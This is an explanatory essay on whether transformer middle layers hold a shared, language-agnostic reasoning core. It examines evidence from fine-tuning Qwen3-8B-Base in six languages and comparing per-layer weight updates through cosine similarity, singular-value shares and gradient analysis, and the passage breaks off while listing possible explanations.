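# Shared middle layers and language-specific outer layers in transformers: evidence from fine-tuning in different languages

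## What is being claimed, and what does a reader need to know first?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen layers. The layers share one design but differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To make a model for a new purpose, developers usually take an existing one, called the base model, and train a copy of it further on narrower material. A copy trained on data in one language, or for one skill, is called a specialist.

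In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained six copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base model, each to reason in a different language: English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. They then compared, layer by layer, how training had changed the weights. The comparison led to two claims that are easy to confuse.

Training pushed the weights of the middle layers in similar directions in all six copies, while the weights of the outer layers, near the input and the output, moved in directions that differed from language to language. Lasbordes and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the middle layers hold a reasoning process common to all languages, and that the layers around them handle particular languages. They word this with some care, writing that the pattern "points to a largely language-agnostic reasoning core".

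Anyone can download the weights and check the observation by arithmetic, without running the models. The interpretation is about what the layers do when the models run, and it could be false even if the observation is correct. Five of the six training sets were translations of the sixth, so similar changes in the weights might partly reflect similar material. The interpretation could also be true without the observation, because a shared process could depend on weights that training barely changed.

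### Inside a transformer

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vector for each token in the text. From there on it keeps one running vector per token, and each layer adds something to it. The value of that vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. (Much of the literature calls the running vector the residual stream.)

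Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token it computes how relevant the current and earlier tokens are, takes a weighted average of material from their hidden states, and adds the result to the token's own vector. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward network works on each token separately. One weight matrix turns the vector into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function then passes or suppresses each of them, and a second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the original length. The entries in the longer list are the network's neurons. Leaving out a rescaling step before each part, the account in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, comes down to two additions per layer:

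h_mid = h + Attention(h and the hidden states of earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(h_mid)

An unembedding matrix turns the last layer's hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

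Because every layer takes in and puts out vectors of the same length, a researcher can replace layer 15 of one copy of a model with layer 15 of another and the network will still run, though how well it runs has to be tested. A researcher can also apply the unembedding matrix early, to a hidden state from a middle layer, to get a rough reading of which tokens that state makes most likely. This technique is called the logit lens.

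*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that hidden states are the only channel between layers and between positions in the text. Information that a question is in French can therefore reach a middle layer only through the hidden states. If the layer processes French and Chinese questions in the same way, either the earlier layers produced hidden states that are alike in the relevant respects, or the middle layer's weights do not respond to the differences.

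### What training changes

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes billions or trillions of tokens from web pages, books and articles. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller, selected set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a desired response. It minimises −log p(response | prompt), which is low when the model gives the desired response a high probability. For a reasoning model, the response begins with a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working towards an answer. The model learns to imitate the trace token by token, so it learns the trace's language as well as its method.

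In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several attempts at a problem instead of imitating a given response. A program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ReasonXL*, after supervised fine-tuning, to train models to reason in German, French, Italian or Spanish. They sampled eight attempts per problem and scored each one on whether its answer was correct, whether its text was in the target language and whether it followed the required format, with a penalty for repetition.

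Reinforcement learning depends on differences between attempts, so it can fail when the attempts don't differ in the behavior being rewarded. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, tried to get Qwen-3-8B to reason in Japanese by rewarding Japanese traces. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 sampled traces contained any Japanese, and those came from prompts that explicitly asked for it. A version of the model with additional Japanese pretraining switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps. Jinnai attributes the first result to the model having no Japanese reasoning for the reward to strengthen. Lasbordes and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn by imitation, so reinforcement learning might leave a different pattern from the one they observed.

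Whatever the method, fine-tuning yields a new set of weights with the same layout as the old one. Subtracting one from the other gives the update:

update at layer L = specialist's weights at layer L − base model's weights at layer L

A model with 8 billion weights and 36 layers, such as the one Lasbordes and colleagues used, has roughly 200 million weights in each layer, so the update at one layer is a list of that many numbers. The update has a size and a direction. The direction is which weights went up, which went down, and in what proportion. Suppose a layer had only three weights. If French training changed them by (+2, −1, 0) and German training by (+4, −2, 0), the German update would be twice as large but would point the same way. A change of (0, 0, +3) would have nothing in common with either. Comparing updates this way makes sense only between copies of one base model, because two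 networks trained separately from scratch can do much the same thing with quite different weights.

### The language of the reasoning trace

The question of a common reasoning core has a practical origin. Reasoning models tend to write their traces in English whatever language the user writes in, so a user who does not read English cannot use the traces to verify an answer. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, treat this as a problem of oversight. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, point to medicine as a field where such checking matters. They also found that a small recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, reasoned in the language of a non-English prompt without being told to in 31 percent of cases on grade-school mathematics and 0.2 percent on harder mathematics.

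Models differ in the language of their reasoning traces. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026), Qwen 3 wrote every trace in English when answering questions about Italian proverbs, while DeepSeek R1 wrote 44 percent in English and the rest in Italian. The dominant language need not be English, since *Language Matters* (2025) describes one or two "hub" languages per model, chiefly English and Chinese.

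In English-pivoted reasoning, the usual arrangement, the model writes its trace in English and its answer in the language of the question. In native reasoning, it writes both in the language of the question. According to *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), models generally reason better in English, but they sometimes make errors in translating the question that they would probably avoid by reasoning in the original language. Forcing native reasoning on a model that was not trained for it lowers accuracy. When Qi and colleagues did this by starting the trace with a phrase in the requested language, a model with 32 billion weights went from writing 46 percent of its traces in that language to 98 percent on competition mathematics, but its accuracy fell from 26 to 17 percent. Training for native reasoning can make the loss much smaller. Mofakhami and colleagues found a loss of no more than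 2 to 3 points on five of their six benchmarks, with competition-level mathematics the exception.

If the interpretation is right, one could avoid the remaining cost by combining layers from two specialists. The outer layers would come from a French specialist, so that the model still writes French, and the middle layers from an English specialist, because English has the most training data. Lasbordes and colleagues tried this kind of layer swap.

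### Weights, hidden states and interventions

Claims about where a network does something rest on different kinds of evidence, and much of the disagreement about multilingual models comes from confusing one kind with another.

Weight evidence comes from measuring how training changes a model's weights. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 separately on six languages and recorded how much each weight changed relative to its starting value.

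Activation evidence concerns what a model represents in its hidden states while it processes text. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models non-English questions, converted the hidden states at every layer into tokens, and counted how many were English. Non-English tokens dominated in the early and late layers, and English tokens dominated in the middle. This led them to hypothesize that a model first understands the question, then solves it in English, then generates an answer in the original language.

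An intervention means changing part of the network and measuring the effect. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that are active mainly for one or two languages and set them to zero. Switching off the neurons for one language damaged the model's predictions mainly in that language, though predictions in related languages also got somewhat worse.

How much a weight moves during fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it matters to the model. In the 2023 study, disturbing the 3 percent of weights that had moved least raised the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from under 100 to over 25,000 in each of 30 languages. Disturbing the 3 percent that had moved most left it under 150. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because measuring relative change tends to put large weights in the "moved least" group, and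 disturbing large weights probably does more damage.

Tang and colleagues found something similar. As a comparison for their own method, they selected weights by how differently fine-tuning in each language had changed them, and set those weights to zero. The resulting damage showed no clear language-specific pattern. Their test used the amount of change and not its direction, so it does not contradict the six-language observation, but it is a reason for caution about inferring a layer's function from how fine-tuning changed it.

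Hidden states are similarly weak evidence of function, because they can contain information that later layers never use. Jinnai therefore calls logit-lens results suggestive rather than causal. Interventions come closest to measuring function, but altering one layer changes the input to every layer after it, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show which computation failed.

"Language-agnostic" means working the same way whatever the language, but papers apply it to different things. Lasbordes and colleagues apply it to a component of the updates, then extend it to a reasoning core. Mofakhami and colleagues apply it to the behaviour of their model, which learned to write traces even in languages for which its training data contained none. Neither finding entails the other, because reasoning habits could spread between languages through different internal routes, and similar updates could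 accompany behaviour that differs by language.

The idea of a shared region is older than the comparisons of update directions. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) combined hidden-state comparisons with an intervention on multilingual BERT, an early model trained on 104 languages. They concluded that its lower layers align the languages and its upper layers are language-agnostic. The upper layers could presumably be shared because tasks such as labelling parts of speech use the same labels in every language, so the model didn't have to produce text in a particular language. In models that do generate text, Tang and colleagues (2024) found language-specific neurons concentrated near both ends of the stack. Later that year, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues drew on that work in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, which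 compared the updates of mathematics and language specialists and exchanged layers between them. The full title of *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) ends with "Everywhere", which suggests that it disputes the placement at the ends. Lasbordes and colleagues extended the weight comparison to long reasoning traces and to specialists that learned the same skills in different languages.

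## What did comparing the updates of six language specialists show?

Comparing specialists can show the effect of language only if they differ in little else, so Lasbordes and colleagues translated a single English corpus. They sampled about 500,000 examples from Dolci-Think-SFT-32B, the Allen Institute for AI's collection for training reasoning models, and kept its mix of subjects. Each example has a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. Mathematics makes up 38 percent of the examples and code 35 percent, but together they account for about 91 percent of the tokens because the mathematical traces are very long, averaging over 19,000 tokens. The remaining examples cover instruction following, science, safety, general chat and structured data.

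Lasbordes and colleagues translated the examples with the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 model. When Gemma translated whole examples in one pass, it sometimes got stuck in loops on the longest ones, and it silently left out the reasoning trace in a small fraction of examples. The researchers therefore cut every example into chunks of about 2,000 tokens, had Gemma translate each chunk separately and joined the results, which made the translations somewhat less coherent. They instructed Gemma to translate the comments in computer code but not the names of variables and functions. They also removed English examples that ask for an answer in a particular language, and discarded translations whose length or repetitiveness looked wrong. This left between 474,000 and 486,000 examples per language. A French example and its Swahili counterpart thus pose the same problem and follow the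 same reasoning, and they presumably share most of their formulas and code word for word.

Training could change every weight in each specialist. All six runs used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and made two passes through the data. Each specialist trained on 10.0 to 10.9 billion tokens in batches of about a million tokens, or roughly 10,000 weight updates.

The runs match in token count, but their sets of examples differ slightly. Qwen's tokenizer cuts Swahili into small pieces, so the average Swahili example takes about 50 percent more tokens than its English original. Training excluded examples longer than 32,768 tokens, which removed 15 percent of the Swahili examples, 7 percent of the French, and about 1 percent each of the English and Chinese. Because these were the longest examples, most of them were probably mathematics.

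The training worked in every language. As the training data increased from 100 million tokens to 10 billion across a series of runs, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 63 to 72 percent in English and from 39 to 60 percent in Swahili.

### Two measures of agreement

To see how the finished specialists differ, one has to subtract the base model's weights from theirs and compare the resulting updates. Fine-tuning moves a model only a short way from its pretrained weights, so comparing the specialists' full weights would show almost nothing. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared seven base models with the assistants that their makers had trained from them, and found a cosine of at least 0.99 between the two sets of weights in every pair. One pair was Qwen3-8B-Base, which Lasbordes and colleagues started from, and Alibaba's own assistant,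 Qwen3-8B. The update between them was 8.4 percent as long as the base weights. If two specialists had updates of that size with nothing in common, their full weights would still have a cosine of about 0.993. If the updates had a cosine of 0.6, the full weights would have a cosine of about 0.997.

The result of this subtraction is often called a *task vector*. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the term and used cosines between task vectors to study how adding several of them to one model can give it several skills. Lasbordes and colleagues made the same comparison one layer at a time.

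Write u_1 to u_6 for the six specialists' updates at some layer, each flattened into a single list of numbers. The dot product u_i · u_j multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Six specialists form 15 pairs, and the first statistic is the average over them:

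update agreement = average over all pairs of (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|)

For the second statistic, Lasbordes and colleagues stacked the six updates as the rows of a matrix and computed its singular values, σ_1 to σ_6, in descending order:

top singular share = σ_1² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + … + σ_6²)

The share is the largest fraction of the sum of the six updates' squared lengths that any single direction can account for. That direction is the line through the origin that gives the largest sum of squared lengths when the updates are projected onto it. If all six updates point along one line, the share is 100 percent.

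These sound like two separate pieces of evidence, but they are close to being one. Suppose that N updates all have length ℓ and that every pair has the same cosine c, which is zero or positive. By symmetry, the best single direction is that of their sum, S. The dot product of any one update with S is ℓ²(1 + (N − 1)c): the update contributes ℓ² with itself and cℓ² with each of the others. The squared length of S is N times that. An update's squared shadow on S is the square of the dot product divided by the squared length of S, and as a fraction of ℓ² it comes to

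top singular share = (1 + (N − 1)c) / N

With six updates, a cosine of 0.6 gives a share of 67 percent, a cosine of 0.3 gives 42 percent, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 25 percent. Unrelated updates still give 17 percent, because each of six perpendicular vectors of equal length accounts for a sixth of the total. The baseline for judging a share of 70 percent is therefore 17 percent, not zero.

Unlike the average cosine, the share depends on the relative sizes of the updates. If six updates are mutually perpendicular but one is twice as long as the others, that one accounts for 4/9 of the total, or 44 percent, even though every cosine between them is zero. The share also depends somewhat on how uneven the 15 cosines are.

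The share measures how much of the total change is common to the six updates, so a high value means that the updates differ little between languages. Lasbordes and colleagues call it a fraction of "cross-language variance", which could mislead a statistician, because variance usually means spread around an average and their formula does not subtract the average. Subtracting it would remove the common part of the six updates, and in the equal-cosine case the share would then be 20 percent at every layer.

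### The profile from input to output

Both statistics are low near the input (layer 0) and the output (layer 35), and they rise steeply between layers 9 and 13. Across layers 13 to 22, the average cosine is about 0.6 and the top singular share is 65 to 74 percent. Under the equal-cosine formula, those shares correspond to cosines of 0.58 to 0.69, so the two results agree about as well as expected. Lasbordes and colleagues note that this pattern fits earlier work on where multilingual models specialise, including that of Bandarkar and colleagues.

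The updates were also comparable in size throughout the stack. This matters because the cosine between two updates does not depend on their size, so it can be 0.6 even if both are too small to affect the model.

Weight decay could have caused that here. At each step, the optimiser shrinks every weight by a tiny fixed proportion to keep weights from growing too large. This pulls all six specialists in the same direction, towards a scaled-down copy of the base model. If training had otherwise left the middle layers unchanged, their updates would have been almost entirely shrinkage, and their cosines would have been close to 1 even though the specialists had learned nothing there. The check rules out the possibility that the middle layers barely changed while the outer layers changed a lot. Weight decay is also an unlikely explanation because, with these training settings, it could have shrunk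 the weights by at most about 0.5 percent over 10,000 steps. If the six updates were close to the 8.4 percent that Altaf measured for Alibaba's assistant, decay would account for well under a hundredth of their squared length.

Rounding can also distort small updates. Developers usually store released models in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits of each weight, so a very small change to a weight may be lost. In Altaf's first experiments, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, between 77 and 98 percent of the weights never changed, and the measured update was an artefact. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, where only 2 percent of the weights stayed the same. Lasbordes and colleagues list bf16 as their training precision, which may refer to the calculations alone or to the stored weights as well. Their runs were long and used a higher learning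 rate than Altaf's, so I expect that few weights were stuck, but counting the unchanged weights would show whether this is true.

### What a cosine of 0.6 means

A toy example with three weights shows how to read the cosine between two updates. Suppose French training changes the weights by (3, 2, 0) and Swahili training changes them by (3, 0, 2). Both updates contain the common part (3, 0, 0). Each has a squared length of 9 + 4 = 13, and their dot product is 9, so their cosine is 9/13, or about 0.69. The common part accounts for 9 of the 13 units of squared length, so in this example the cosine equals the shared fraction of each update's squared length.

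Suppose each update is u_i = m + r_i, where m is the same for all specialists and the remainders r_i are perpendicular to m and to one another. The dot product of two different updates is then m · m, so their cosine is the squared length of m divided by the squared length of an update. Even in the layers where agreement is highest, a cosine of 0.6 means that about 60 percent of each update's squared length is common to the six languages and 40 percent is not.

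The remainder makes up 40 percent of the update's squared length, but its length is 63 percent of the whole update's (the square root of 0.4), and the common part's is 77 percent. The English and French updates have a cosine of 0.6, so the two specialists' middle layers are 0.89 update-lengths apart, nearly as far as either is from the base model. If the updates were perpendicular, the distance would be 1.41. The middle-layer weights therefore differ considerably among the six specialists, and only a layer swap can test whether the layers are interchangeable in use.

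The decomposition also explains why the top singular share is 67 percent rather than 60. The best single direction for six updates is roughly the direction of their average. An average of only six still contains a sixth of the remainders, so the share is about 0.60 + 0.40/6 = 0.67. With hundreds of specialists, it would be close to 60 percent.

Jang, Yun and Han (2024) found in *Model Stock* that real updates to image models can fit this picture very closely. They fine-tuned the same pretrained model 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which controls such things as the order of the training images. At each layer, the 50 updates had almost exactly the same length, as well as almost exactly the same angle between every pair. Each update is therefore the sum of a common centre and a remainder, and the remainders are almost equal in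 length and almost perpendicular to one another.

All 50 models had the same training data, and no languages were involved. The remainders came from chance alone and did not improve accuracy. Averaging the 50 models, which nearly cancels the remainders, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 79.7 to 80.6 percent and on altered or unusual images from 46.4 to 48.9 percent.

The 40 percent should therefore not be called "the language-specific part", because some of it is probably disagreement that any two runs would show. Lasbordes and colleagues trained one native specialist per language, so their data cannot separate this disagreement from the effect of language. A second French run with a new seed would help a great deal. If its middle layers agreed with the first run's at 0.6, changing the language would have had no effect on agreement there. If they agreed at 0.9, most of the 40 percent would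 be due to language. The same run would help interpret the outer layers, where low agreement between French and German means little unless two French runs agree much better.

### How high is high, and how low is low?

The cosine between two random vectors in P dimensions is zero on average, with a typical deviation of about 1/√P. One layer of Qwen3-8B has about 193 million weights, so the typical deviation is about 0.00007. A cosine of 0.01, though too small to see on most charts, would be more than a hundred times the deviation expected by chance.

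Random vectors are too easy a standard, though, because training favours some directions whatever the data. Altaf's experiments provide a more realistic one. Altaf fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on instructions with answers, on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on the same articles with the word order scrambled, and repeated several of the runs with a new seed and a new sample of the same kind of data. Across different kinds of data, the strongest directions in the updates overlapped four to six times more than random ones would. However, the overlap measure ignores sign, and the ordinary cosines were a few thousandths.

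*ACLArena* (2026) reports similar values for the same base model that Lasbordes and colleagues used. The model was trained with reinforcement learning in four domains, one after another, including mathematics, web search and online shopping. The cosine between any two domains' isolated contributions was at most 0.004 in absolute value.

| Updates compared | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors the size of one Qwen3-8B layer | 0, typically within 0.00007 | calculation |
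| Instructions, Wikipedia and code, against one another | 0.003 to 0.006 | Altaf |
| Reinforcement learning in four domains, each step taken separately | 0.004 at most | *ACLArena* |
| The same articles with normal and scrambled word order | 0.07 and 0.10 | Altaf |
| Same kind of data, new seed and new sample | 0.08 to 0.19 (Qwen2.5), 0.33 to 0.42 (SmolLM2) | Altaf |
| Python code, with a longer second run that reused nearly all the first run's data | 0.45 and 0.68 | Altaf |
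| Six languages, layers 13 to 22 | about 0.6 | Lasbordes and colleagues |

By this standard, 0.6 is very high. It is higher than any of Altaf's twins reached and close to the values for two runs that shared nearly all their data. The six corpora also share nearly all their content, so translated data is an obvious possible cause of the agreement. But the two studies' cosines are not strictly comparable. Altaf's models are less than a tenth the size of Qwen3-8B and were trained on about five million tokens, roughly two thousand times fewer than the specialists. The same pair of runs also gave quite different cosines in Altaf's two models. Altaf averaged over all the matrices in the network, whereas Lasbordes and colleagues kept the layers separate.

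The table is more useful for the outer layers. Lasbordes and colleagues plot the agreement there but give no numbers, and write that the updates "diverge along language-specific directions". A low positive cosine would mean something weaker than divergence. A value of 0.1, for example, would be low next to 0.6, but it would be at least fifteen times what Altaf found for unrelated data and about the same as the value for two Wikipedia runs on Qwen2.5. In that case the updates to the outer layers would also have a common component, only a smaller one than in the middle layers.

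LightOn, where two of the three researchers work, has released the French specialist as *Qwen3-8B-FR*, and the English one is available alongside it. Subtracting the base model's weights from each and computing the cosine similarity between the two updates at each layer would give the missing numbers for that pair, which could settle the question.

### What the averages hide

An average over 15 pairs can hide large differences between them. Suppose the updates for five of the languages have a cosine of 0.8 with one another, but the Swahili update has a cosine of only 0.2 with each of them. The average would still be 0.6. The top singular share would not reveal the outlier either, because it would be 71 percent, well inside the range that Lasbordes and colleagues report. Swahili is the language most likely to differ from the rest, since the base model was probably pretrained on little of it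 and its training set lost the most examples. A table of the 15 cosines at each layer would show whether all six languages share a direction or whether English, Chinese and the three other European languages share one that Swahili mostly lacks.

Flattening a layer into one list hides differences between its parts. According to Alibaba's published configuration for Qwen3-8B, each layer's feed-forward network has three matrices of 4,096 by 12,288 weights, or 151 million weights, while the attention part has 42 million. If training changes both parts by similar amounts per weight, the feed-forward network accounts for 78 percent of the update's squared length and largely determines the cosine. Feed-forward updates with a cosine of 0.75 and attention updates with a cosine of only 0.05 would together give 0.6.

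Only attention moves information between tokens, so a claim about a common way of reasoning should hold for attention too. The reported figure could be the same whether agreement in attention was strong or almost absent. Bandarkar and colleagues reported their own measurements for each matrix separately, and the values within a single layer differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so there is no reason to expect the parts of a layer to behave alike.

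The statistics also leave out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which belong to no layer. Qwen reports that the base model has 8.2 billion weights, 6.95 billion of them outside the embeddings, so the profile omits about 15 percent of the model. The omitted weights are the ones most directly tied to particular words. If learning to reason in Swahili mainly changes how the model reads and produces Swahili tokens, part of that change is in these matrices. The profile may therefore understate how language-specific the two ends of the network are.

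This profile also comes from a single base model. Lasbordes and colleagues repeated some of their work with another model, SmolLM3-3B, but only in French and only for accuracy and the layer swap. We don't yet know whether models with a different pretraining mix show the same profile.

### From direction to function

Even a complete set of cosines would not show what the layers do, because updates that point in unrelated directions can have nearly the same effect. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained the same model with 15 random seeds, using low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and learn the update as the product of two thin matrices. Updates from two seeds had an average cosine of only 0.026. Yet the changes they produced in the network's internal features agreed at 0.86 by the layer used for the study's predictions, and an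 adapter from one seed worked almost perfectly with the final prediction step trained for another.

The cause is specific to adapters. One of the two thin matrices starts out random and hardly changes in training, which confines each seed's update to its own random subspace of the weight space. Lasbordes and colleagues trained all the weights directly, so the low cosines they found in the outer layers need another explanation. Even so, dissimilar updates do not prove dissimilar functions, and the outer layers of the French and German specialists might have changed in different directions yet function similarly.

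A high cosine can also be misleading. In *ACLArena*, the total updates for online shopping and for instruction following had a cosine of 0.98 because the instruction-following model started from the shopping model and moved only slightly further from the base. The two tasks' own contributions were almost perpendicular. The six language specialists all started from the base model, so they share no training history after pretraining. But they all had to learn some things that have little to do with reasoning, such as the format of a question followed by a long trace and an answer, and a cosine cannot separate those from the rest of what they learned.

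What a model gains from fine-tuning still depends on the direction in which its weights move, and most directions severely damage the model. Altaf took the update that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into an assistant and replaced it with random numbers of the same overall size. The base model had solved 59.5 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the assistant had solved 64.5 percent. With the random update, accuracy fell to between 4 and 5 percent. When the random update was given the same singular values as the real one, so that only its directions were random, accuracy was 5.8 percent.

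It is hard to infer what two models compute from partial agreement between the directions of their updates. The 60 percent that the languages have in common could contain the reasoning skill, the format of the traces, or both, and the remaining 40 percent could be noise or could include something essential to each language. Even identical updates would not guarantee that a layer does the same work in both models, because its output also depends on the hidden states it receives. By layer 13, the French and Swahili specialists have already passed their text through a dozen layers that training changed in largely different ways.

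## Why would updates from different languages agree in the middle?

If the middle layers receive similar hidden states whatever the language, the way training computes weight changes makes updates from different languages more likely to agree there. This makes the shape of the profile much less surprising, but it does not explain why agreement reaches 0.6. A shared reasoning process is only one of several possible causes.

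### The gradient of a weight matrix

Training moves each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Nearly all of a layer's weights are in matrices W that turn an input vector x into an output vector y = Wx. For most of these matrices, x is a token's hidden state after rescaling. The error signal d is the vector of rates at which the loss rises with each entry of y.

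Each output is a sum, y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + …, so raising the weight W_ij by a tiny amount ε raises y_i by ε x_j and the loss by d_i ε x_j. The gradient for W_ij is therefore d_i x_j. The matrix of all these products is the outer product of d and x. If another token has the input x′ and the error signal d′, the dot product of the two tokens' gradients is

Σ_ij (d_i x_j)(d′_i x′_j) = (d · d′)(x · x′)

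Dividing by the lengths gives

cosine of the gradients = cosine(d, d′) × cosine(x, x′)

Suppose a French token has input x = (3, 1) and error signal d = (2, 1), and a Swahili token has input x′ = (1, 3) and error signal d′ = (1, 2). The French gradient has the rows (6, 2) and (3, 1), and the Swahili gradient has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 6). Their dot product is 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24, which equals the dot product of the error signals, 4, times the dot product of the inputs, 6. The inputs have a cosine of 0.6 and the error signals have a cosine of 0.8, so the gradients have a cosine of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the Swahili error signal were (−1, 2), it would be perpendicular to the French one, and the two gradients would be perpendicular too, even if the inputs were identical.

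Agreement thus needs similar inputs and similar error signals together. Near the input of the network, x differs between languages, because French and Swahili words have different embedding vectors and only a few layers have processed them. Near the output, d differs. At the last hidden state, leaving out the final rescaling, the error signal is

d = Σ_k p_k u_k − u_target

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to token k, and u_k is that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. If one specialist should write the French *donc* and another the Swahili *kwa hiyo*, both meaning "therefore", their error signals contain different target vectors.

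Training computes error signals backwards from the output. Each layer adds something to the hidden state, so the error signal before a layer is the one after it plus a term that depends on the layer's weights. If the late layers turn a representation common to all languages into French words, this term turns errors about French words back into errors about the common representation. The original word-level error also passes down unchanged, which should keep the cosine between different languages' error signals well below 1. As an invented example, suppose the cosines at the bottom, middle and top of the stack are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 between inputs, and 0.6, 0.75 and 0.1 between error signals. The gradients would then have cosines of 0.12, 0.60 and 0.04.

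An older translation experiment varies the two factors separately. In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) trained one model to translate from 25 languages into English and another to translate from English into the same 25. They then compared the gradients for different languages on 3,000 sentences with the same meaning in each language. From the bottom layers to the top, the gradients became more similar in the model translating into English and less similar in the model translating from English. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the target words, as the formula predicts. The six reasoning specialists differ in both their inputs and their targets, so agreement should be low at both ends.

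The translation experiment measured gradients inside jointly trained models, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't confirm it for separately trained specialists. The part of the argument about inputs has more direct support, since *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports similar hidden states across languages in reasoning models. Error signals have been studied less. Wang and colleagues also found that related languages have more similar gradients, with the European languages forming a large cluster. This is another reason to suspect that the values for Chinese and Swahili are below the average of 0.6.

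A real training step averages the gradients of about a million tokens. The dot product of a French batch's gradient and a Swahili batch's gradient is therefore an average over all pairs of one French token and one Swahili token. A pair increases the agreement if the two tokens have similar inputs and similar error signals, and reduces it if only one of the two cosines, between the inputs or between the error signals, is negative. The gradients can therefore agree even when the two batches contain different problems.

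### From single steps to finished updates

The optimiser does not apply these gradients as they are. Lasbordes and colleagues used AdamW, which keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Apart from weight decay and a tiny constant, it changes the weight by

−learning rate × m / √v

AdamW divides m by √v, so weights whose gradients are usually small take steps about as large as the others. At the first step, m/√v is +1 or −1, the sign of the gradient. In the example above, all the entries of both gradients are positive, so the two steps would be identical and the cosine would rise from 0.48 to 1. AdamW can also lower agreement. If the entries follow a bell curve around zero, a cosine of 0.6 between two gradients becomes about 0.41 between their signs. We therefore can't factor the measured 0.6 into a cosine of inputs and a cosine of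 error signals.

The length of training matters even more. Suppose that every step consists of a part of length a that always points the same way in every run, and a random part of length b that is independent from step to step and from run to run. After T steps the common part has length aT, but the random parts partly cancel and have a combined length of only about b√T. The cosine between two runs is then

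T a² / (T a² + b²)

If single steps from two runs have a cosine of 0.001, the finished updates have a cosine of 0.60 after 1,500 steps and 0.91 after 10,000. Two specialists can therefore agree strongly even if their individual steps look unrelated. Systematic differences between languages accumulate as fast as the part they share, so more training would not remove them.

In Jang and colleagues' image models, the angle between runs that differed only in the random seed shrank steadily during training, as predicted, but it didn't reach zero. They don't state the average angle as a number, but the distances they report before and after averaging imply a cosine of roughly 0.5 after 16 passes through the same images. The simple model predicts a cosine much closer to 1. Real runs presumably diverge because each step changes the weights at which the next gradient is computed, so early differences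 persist or grow.

That 0.5 is striking beside the 0.6 for six languages. If language models behaved like these image models, two models fine-tuned on French might agree little better than one fine-tuned on French and one on German. This is only a possibility, because the networks, tasks and training lengths are so different.

### Four explanations

The gradient argument accounts for a peak in the middle whenever hidden states and error signals are similar across languages there. That similarity could come from reasoning, translated text or a common style of writing, and the location of the peak doesn't favour any of these explanations. Distinguishing them requires measuring how much the updates agree and what makes that agreement rise or fall.

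Lasbordes and colleagues favour a shared reasoning process as the explanation. If the base model already solves problems in its middle layers in much the same way whatever the language, fine-tuning on reasoning would improve that one process, and the same weight changes would serve French and Swahili. The specialists should then still agree if they were trained on entirely different problems in each language, and should agree much less if they learned something other than reasoning. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) identifies a "core" of weights that are important in several languages under matched training, but warns that such a core does not guarantee a single language-agnostic algorithm.

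The specialists' updates might also agree because the specialists trained on the same content. Some tokens, such as digits, formulas and variable names in code, are identical in every language and could produce similar updates. The rest of the text describes the same solution steps in different words, so the middle layers may learn similar facts and methods from it. Both effects should weaken if the specialist for each language trained on different problems.

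A third possibility is that all six specialists learned the same general habits. The base model had to learn to write traces many thousands of tokens long, check its work, go back when a step failed and stop with an answer. Learning these habits may require much the same weight changes in any language, without making the model better at any particular inference. The loss covered only the trace and the answer, and the trace is usually much longer, so these habits could account for much of the training signal.

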